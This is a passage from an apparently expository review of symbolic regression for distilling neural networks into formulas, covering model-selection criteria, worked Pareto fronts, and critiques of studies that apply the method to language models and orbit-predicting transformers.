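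Bayesian methods score each formula by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all plausible values of its constants. This average, called the evidence, automatically penalises extra constants, and MDL approximates it under certain assumptions. The evidence depends on which values count as plausible. Widening the range allowed for a constant from a width of 1 to 1,000 lowers the evidence by a factor of about 1,000, or 10 bits. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) avoids choosing a range by applying a fixed penalty per constant, about 3.3 bits for 100 data points, but *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) argues that BIC is not a robust approximation without a well-motivated range. The paper also uses a language model to assign higher probabilities to formulas with familiar arrangements of operators.

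*A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression* (Soltani and Kronberger, 2026) compares MDL with BIC, two versions of the Akaike criterion, and a method based on resampling the data. On most of the seven synthetic datasets, MDL chose the formulas with the lowest test error and the shortest length. Soltani and Kronberger made the candidates by altering the true formula, so the results show how well the criteria choose among formulas similar to it.

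None of these measures directly captures what people can understand. Wetzel argues that familiar building blocks, short length, and context all matter. Physicists understand the formula for the wavelength of a particle, λ = h/p, because they know what it means for matter, and not just because it is short. Expression trees can account for the building blocks and the length, but not the context. A physicist might well recognise x² + x⁴/2 as the energy of a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The formula exp(x²) − 1 has about half as many nodes but suggests no similar interpretation.

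### One front, three answers

The selection score, the drop in log error per added unit of complexity, can also favour the wrong formula. The first section showed part of the front that Cranmer and colleagues published for the inverse-square force in two dimensions. These are its last seven formulas, with scores calculated from the published errors:

| Complexity | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
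| 8 | −184 Δy / r² | 914 | 0.255 |
| 12 | −142 m₂Δy / r³ | 160 | 0.435 |
| 14 | (2.78 − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 131 | 0.099 |
| 16 | (31.6 Δx − 152 m₂Δy) / r³ | 69.4 | 0.319 |
| 18 | (3.61 + 20.9 Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 42.3 | 0.248 |
| 20 | (6.07 + 19.9 m₂Δx − 154 m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.4 | 0.416 |
| 22 | 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3 m₂Δx − 153 m₂Δy) / r³ | 18.0 | 0.012 |

Cranmer and colleagues define the best model as the one with the highest score. By the published errors, the formula at complexity 12 scores highest. It omits one of the two force components, and its error is almost nine times that of the formula at complexity 20.

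The margin is small. If the error at complexity 12 had been 8% higher, the formula at 20 would have won. It would also have won if cubing r had counted for one more unit of complexity, because the drop from 914 to 160 would then have been spread over five units instead of four.

Other rules choose differently:

| Rule | Complexity chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest score | 12 |
| PySR's current default | 20 |
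| AI Feynman's description length | 20 |
| MDL, treating 5,000 examples as independent noisy measurements | 22 |

PySR's default considers only the last two formulas, because the errors of the others are too far above the lowest. Under AI Feynman's measure, going from 20 to 22 symbols saves about 2.5 bits, less than the two extra symbols add. Under MDL, the same step saves about 177 bits, because even a 2% improvement over 5,000 examples counts as strong evidence. A network's outputs contain no random noise, so the remaining errors are systematic differences between the network and the formula, not the random measurement errors for which this would be sensible. Given enough examples, longer formulas that follow the network's quirks will keep scoring better under MDL.

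The formula at complexity 20 is not exactly the law either, because the 6.07 adds a term that grows as 1/r³. Without that constant, the formula would have the exact form of the law and a complexity of 18. That simpler formula isn't on the front, so no selection rule could choose it. The search either missed it or found that it fitted the network worse than the formula listed at 18, which leaves m₂ out of the Δx term.

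Cranmer and colleagues report that the score gave the best recoveries in a variety of tests. Wetzel also found that the correct formula is often at the steepest drop in the front, but in one of the first six experiments it was in a very flat region. Desmond argues that rules for picking a point on the front have no rigorous justification and can radically change the result.

### Choosing by performance on the task

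A formula can also be chosen by testing each candidate on the task it will be used for. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* does this to find inputs that make a control system violate its safety requirements, using as few test runs as possible. Its experiments use a simulated magnet that floats above a coil and is controlled by a neural network.

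The researchers trained a second, small network to compute how fast the magnet's state changes, and distilled it into formulas. The formula that best matched the network's rates of change (complexity 30) reproduced whole recorded trajectories less accurately than a simpler one (complexity 23).

The two tests can rank formulas differently because errors in a rate add up over time. A formula whose rate is always 0.01 too high is off by 0.2 after 20 seconds. Another formula's rate might be off by 0.05 but alternate quickly between too high and too low, so its errors mostly cancel. The second formula matches the rates less well but may predict the trajectory better.

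The researchers always choose the formula with the lowest trajectory error, after discarding any that become unstable in simulation or do not respond to the input. They use it to calculate an input that should make the system violate a safety requirement, then try that input on the system itself. If the attempt fails, they add the result to the training data. For two of the three safety requirements, all ten repetitions of the experiment found a violation within four rounds, and for the third, six out of ten did. The formula only needs to be accurate enough to suggest a good test, even if it is not the true law.

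The same trajectories were used to train the network and to choose the formula, so the comparison between 23 and 30 does not show which would predict new trajectories better. Holding some back would have tested this, but each trajectory requires another run of the system, which the method is meant to avoid.

### Reporting the front and repeating the search

Publishing the whole front, with the errors and the complexity measure, lets readers apply a different selection rule. They can check the inverse-square example only because Cranmer and colleagues published all the formulas, not just the chosen one.

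Repeated runs show how much a result depends on chance. Rerunning the search on the same network with a different random seed tests whether the search is reliable. Training a new network each time also tests whether the formula depends on the starting weights. This effect can be large, as in the SINDy autoencoder's ten training runs, which produced models of very different lengths. When a network learns a hidden quantity, formulas from different runs may look different but describe the same quantity, so researchers should compare the directions of their gradients.

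Runs can agree on the wrong formula when more than one fits the data. Given a single shallow-water wave, every run could return u_t = −c·u_x, because it fits perfectly and is shorter than the correct law, the Korteweg–De Vries equation.

In such cases, only new data can decide between the formulas, and measurements are most useful where the formulas' predictions differ widely. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) notes that laws with closely spaced responses require more repeated measurements to tell apart, and that a small error in the response can mean a large error in the law. The polynomial and the exponential differ by only 0.0028 at x = 0.5. With random errors of 0.01, a researcher would need about 117 measurements there for the difference to reach three standard errors. At x = 1, the two formulas differ by 0.22, and one measurement would be enough.

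## Why the method rarely works on language models

Researchers can use new measurements to choose between rival formulas when they can name and vary the inputs. The inputs to a component deep inside a language model are thousands of unnamed numbers, and a search over them seldom finds a short formula that matches the component. The exceptions are formulas for narrow tasks such as adding numbers, and researchers found most of them by studying the network's internals.

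A language model is a transformer that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from other tokens, and then an MLP transforms each token's list separately. Both add their results to the list. The MLP is the natural part to distil because it has clear inputs and outputs.

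### Six obstacles

Size is the most obvious difficulty. Each MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. PySR limits formulas to 30 nodes by default, so a formula can contain at most 15 variables and constants. Choosing from 1,536 variables instead of five multiplies the number of ways to fill those 15 places by about 10³⁷. Each output also needs its own search. At five minutes each, about the rate for the particle networks, one layer would take more than five days and all 28 layers about five months.

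The numbers inside a transformer also have no labels, unlike the masses and distances that researchers gave the search in the particle experiments. As in the Lorenz network, training puts little pressure on any single number to have its own meaning, because later layers can separate quantities that are mixed together. Even an exact formula, such as "output 40 equals 0.3 times input 712 times input 1,105", would not explain the computation until someone worked out what those inputs represent.

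Several features can share the same directions, which researchers call superposition. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, describe this kind of entanglement as the main obstacle to extracting formulas from transformers. In an invented example, three features a, b and c, none of them ever negative, share two numbers:

x = a − 0.5b − 0.5c

y = 0.87b − 0.87c

Suppose the layer's output is b. A search given only x and y has to find max(0, 0.87y − 0.5x) instead. This formula is right only when one feature is active at a time. If a and b are both 1, it returns 0.5 instead of 1. A real layer may represent many more features than it has activations, so a rule that is short when written in terms of features can be very long when written in terms of activations.

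Tokens are discrete, whereas most formulas assume that nearby inputs have similar effects. *From Kepler to Newton* shows the problem in the orbit-predicting transformer from the first section. That network read positions as tokens, with 7,000 bins per coordinate, and each bin started training with its own random list of numbers. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. In smaller tests on sine waves, the readout's error followed

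1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of different tokens and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the vocabulary therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. Positions at least have a true order for the network to recover, and most words have none.

One computation can also be spread over many layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, traced how the model GPT-J adds two numbers below 100. They needed 11 of the model's 28 MLPs and about 20 attention heads to account for most of the effect, so even a perfect formula for one of those MLPs would describe only part of how the model adds.

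Finally, there may be no compact law to find. Nobody knows a short formula for predicting the next word of a text. Even where a simple rule exists, a network need not learn it, because it only has to distinguish cases that call for different predictions. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had wrong pieces but allowed the same legal moves as the true ones.

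### Replacing layers of Qwen

Tan and colleagues tried to avoid the size problem in Qwen2.5-1.5B by using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. They ran about 178,000 tokens from the WikiText dataset through the model and reduced each MLP's 1,536 inputs to 32 components and its 1,536 outputs to eight. PySR then searched for eight formulas per layer, using 6,000 tokens and 5,000 rounds of evolution. A matrix converts the eight results back into 1,536 numbers.

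They distilled all 28 layers separately, ranked them by how much each replacement raised the model's perplexity, and replaced them in that order, starting with the smallest increase. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The unmodified model's perplexity was 10.62 on the validation text used for the ranking and 10.79 on the test text.

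The table shows how much perplexity rose on the test text. The "PCA only" control runs the original MLP, but with its inputs and outputs restricted to the same components. The last control has no MLP.

| Layers changed | Formulas | PCA only | No MLP | Extra speed with formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 | 2.4% |
| 3 | 1.651 | 1.653 | 2.249 | 7.4% |
| 5 | 3.415 | 4.274 | 4.555 | 12.6% |
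| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 | 28.8% |

In one layer, restricting the original MLP to eight principal components of its output did as much harm as replacing it with formulas. Both versions hold the rest of the output at its average, so most of the information is lost before the search for formulas begins. PCA also picks directions by how much they vary, and a direction that varies little may still matter to later layers. Removing this MLP completely worsens performance by 0.565, and the formulas recover 0.121 of that, or about a fifth.

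Tan and colleagues conclude that the main source of loss at most points is the reduced input dimension, not the formulas. With up to three layers replaced, the formulas and the real MLPs on reduced inputs lose almost the same amount. With more layers replaced, the formulas do clearly better, possibly because the search fitted them to reduced inputs, which the MLPs never received in training.

The damage from replacing layers also compounds. Replacing the ten layers one at a time raises perplexity by amounts that add up to 4.9 on the validation text, but replacing them all at once raises it by 19.7 on the test text. Perplexity is an exponential measure, so the combined rise should be larger than the sum, but that effect alone would bring it to only about 6.

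Tan and colleagues did not test a more telling control, a linear map from the 32 inputs to the eight outputs, which has 256 weights and eight constants and takes a moment to fit. Under PySR's default size limit, a formula can give separate weights to at most seven inputs, so a linear map could use much more of the input. They also did not test replacing the MLP's output with its average, which the PCA step adds back in any case. Without these controls, the experiment cannot show that symbolic regression contributes anything beyond ordinary compression.

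They compare the modified models with other small language models and report that the versions with one to seven replaced layers lie on the Pareto front of speed and perplexity. Their figures don't support this for five layers or more. With five layers replaced, Qwen has a perplexity of 14.21 and processes 5,302 tokens per second, while Llama-3.2-1B has the same perplexity and processes 6,048. With six or seven layers replaced, Qwen is slower than Llama and has a higher perplexity. The comparison is rough because perplexity depends on how each model divides text into tokens.

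### The collapse of layer 1

Layers at the ends of the network were much harder to replace than those in the middle. The table shows how much perplexity on the validation text rises when one layer is replaced, with layers numbered from 0.

| Layer | PCA only | Formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6 | 106.7 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 1,981.7 |
| 15 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 27 | 5.9 | 6.3 |

In layer 0, most of the damage comes from the dimension cut. In layer 1, the real MLP still works fairly well after the cut, so the problem is the formulas. Tan and colleagues don't explain why the formulas fail. The search allowed reciprocals and exponentials and used only 6,000 tokens. A formula containing 1/(p − 0.2), where p is one of the 32 inputs, might fit all of those tokens and still produce an enormous value for a new token with p close to 0.2. Attention would then carry that value to later tokens in the same passage.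 Or the formulas may have missed a rare but large output that later layers depend on. Comparing the formulas' outputs with the MLP's on the validation text would show which happened.

The formulas for the other layers also explain little. Tan and colleagues present them as a way to run a model faster and do not interpret any of them. Each input and each output is a mixture of 1,536 unnamed numbers. The two matrices that convert between components and activations contain about 61,000 numbers, far fewer than the MLP's 41 million weights but still far too many to read. The formulas also copy the network poorly. They recover only a fifth of one layer's contribution, and the model can almost do without that layer.

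### Arithmetic seen from outside

Tan and colleagues also treated a whole language model as a single function. They asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to add two numbers, multiply them, count the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, and convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A program extracted the number from each reply, and PySR searched for a formula that turns the numbers in the question into the model's answer. This avoids unnamed activations, and a short law exists for each task. For addition, PySR selected

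answer = x₀ + x₁ · [1/(x₀ − 70.16) + 1.07 − 0.00013 · (x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))]

The correct formula, x₀ + x₁, was also on the Pareto front. Tan and colleagues write that the selection score picked the stranger formula, but the full front in SymTorch's notebook for this experiment, *LLM Learned Operations*, shows that the plain sum had the highest score, at 1.42 against 0.11. PySR's default rule discarded the sum before comparing scores, because its loss of 8,858 was far above the cut-off of about 1,057.

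Most of that loss seems to come from one wrong answer. The search used 50 pairs of numbers and the loss is the mean squared error, so a single answer that was 600 too low would add 600²/50 = 7,200. Another formula on the printed fronts adds a reciprocal to the plain sum, and the reciprocal is tiny for most numbers but about −600 at x₀ = 69. This formula lowers the loss from 8,858 to 1,657, a drop of 7,201. Eight answers wrong by 100 would produce roughly the remaining loss, and the SymTorch notebook shows the model making a mistake of this size, giving 972 + 373 as 1445 instead of 1345.

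The reciprocal in the selected formula also fits a single point, and it makes the formula wrong near that point. For 70 + 500, the formula gives about −2,460 instead of 570. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic, but a search on 50 examples cannot distinguish a systematic error from a one-off mistake. The multiplication formula probably has the same problem, since one reciprocal removes more than 99% of the loss.

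Two of the other results are also doubtful. The published formula for temperature converts 30°C to 32.4°F instead of 86°F, so either it contains a misprint or it describes the model very badly. In the counting task, the correct formula was not on the Pareto front. Tan and colleagues suggest a link with theoretical limits on how well transformers can count, but those limits concern strings of any length. The notebook used 25 strings of four binary digits, and only 16 different strings of that length exist, so a long formula can memorise the answers.

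### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues trained their 109-million-weight orbit-predicting transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error for a planet's next position was about 6,000 times lower than that of a baseline that predicts the planet will stay where it is.

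Kepler could also predict orbits without knowing about forces, so the researchers tested whether the network could use Newton's mechanics on a new task. They trained it further on 9,000 single-planet systems to output the strength of the force on the planet. They made the test easy by adding two known force values from each of 1,000 test systems to the training data, so the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. They also kept only the 5,000 test moments most similar to the training data.

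They then gave PySR the true masses and distances along with 1,000 of the network's force predictions, and repeated this with five random samples, which they call galaxies. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sine, cosine and exponentials, up to a complexity of 20. In place of m₁m₂/r², it returned these formulas, each up to a constant factor:

| Sample | Formula for the force |
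|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of the formulas contains both masses and the distance, and three leave out the distance. The second and fifth can only take values between 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, the variation in distance across the simulations is enough by itself to change the force by a factor of nearly 20,000.

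To check that the search could find Newton's law, Vafa and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple method that is given the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on this method's predictions recovered the law for all five samples, so the transformer's predictions did not follow it.

It is less clear whether the transformer "constructs different laws for each sample", as the paper claims. All five samples came from one trained network and one set of test systems. If no short formula fits the network's predictions, the search will still return a poor fit, and chance can determine which one. The researchers list the formulas but not their errors, so readers cannot tell how well any of them describes the network.

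A second test, which did not use formulas, supports the same conclusion. Vafa and colleagues trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. A network that represents those quantities should treat similar states alike, but this one often gave similar predictions for very different states. In a simpler set-up, with two bodies of similar mass, symbolic regression still produced the wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

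They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without telling the models that those ten values were forces. Most of the models' guesses for the other moments were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from them.

*From Kepler to Newton* argues that the transformer failed because of its set-up, and tries a different set-up on a simpler simulation, with one planet and a star of fixed mass. The network receives coordinates as continuous numbers instead of tokens, and training adds noise to them so that the network learns to correct small errors before they build up. The study then varies how many past positions the network can see, and measures how well a linear readout of its activations recovers the force and the shape of the orbit.

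| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are enough to calculate a velocity, and the velocity and force determine the next position. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. That network also predicted more accurately, so choosing by accuracy would have favoured the network in which the force is harder to identify.

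Limiting the view to two positions builds in knowledge of Newtonian mechanics, although the researchers describe it as a minimal assumption. A linear readout also works only for a quantity chosen in advance, and it does not show that the network uses that quantity. The researchers did not search for a formula, and they say a fully automatic version would need a symbolic regression step.

### Formulas found by looking inside

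Formulas do describe some transformers well. The best-known case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that transformers with a single layer solve it with angles. On the 12-hour dial, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network can then add the angles with the identities

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

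sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

which give 0.5 and 0.87 here. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, the position of 2 on the dial. This became known as the Clock algorithm. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that some transformers trained on the same task use another method, which they called Pizza. A formula search on the inputs and outputs could not tell the two apart, because both compute the same sum.

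Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock in three general language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They began by recording GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves, showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and another analysis showed a part that grows steadily with the number. They combined these into one formula for the activations of a number a:

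activations = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a matrix fitted by linear regression. The wave with period 10 follows the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. With a single period, the formula traces a helix, so the full shape, with all its periods, is called a generalised helix.

To check that the model uses the helix, they gave GPT-J an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with the helix formula's values for a different number. They then measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the changed problem. The real activations for the different number raised it by 8.34, and the helix raised it by 7.21. Nine PCA components, matching the number of terms in the helix, raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication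 by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it does not capture all of the model's information about numbers.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert that into the answer.

The researchers also fitted formulas to single neurons. They selected 4,587 of them, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons held at their average values, GPT-J still solved 80% of the problems. For the input to each selected neuron, they fitted

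Σ cₜ t + Σ c_Tt cos(2π(t − d_Tt)/T)

where t stands for a, b and a + b in turn, and T for the four periods. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance.

These formulas were fitted to parts of a trained language model without symbolic regression. Their form came from the Fourier analysis, and gradient descent fitted the 27 constants for each neuron. Written as an expression tree, one formula has about 130 nodes, more than four times PySR's default limit, and the formulas for all the neurons contain about 124,000 constants. People can still understand them because they all follow the same pattern.

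This account is incomplete because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one, though they suspect that the model uses the identities above. Llama3.1-8B also relies less on the helix than the other two models do. Researchers disagree about whether language models use a single algorithm for arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue that they use a collection of rules of thumb held by individual neurons.

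### A transformer built for formula search

Zhang and colleagues avoid most of the obstacles by changing the network before training it. Their Discrete Transformer stores its working values as a list of separate numbers. Each part adds a new number to the end of the list, so features cannot share directions as they can in an ordinary transformer, where each part adds its results to the existing numbers. Attention can only copy a single value from one position to another. Each MLP learns which two numbers to read and returns one. Training gradually turns these soft choices into definite ones.

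PySR then has to find a formula with two inputs and one output, a problem size it handles well. A separate test identifies what each attention head does, such as copying the previous value or the largest recent one. The software combines the pieces into a short Python program.

One task was to compare two bits, x and y, and output 1 if they differ. The search found this formula for the MLP:

v = 3.57 (x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

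The network's final layer multiplies v by −0.56 and adds 0.17x and 0.17y. Substituting the formula for v gives an expression very close to x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. As in the pruning demo, the law appears only after someone combines the formulas.

Programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were completely accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as a damped oscillator, which MIPS cannot process. Its accuracy was only 2% on a simulated magnetic force and 67% on division by 3.

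None of the tasks involves language, and Zhang and colleagues excluded any whose rules cannot be written with PySR's standard operators. The restrictions that make the formulas easy to find also limit what the network can compute. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.
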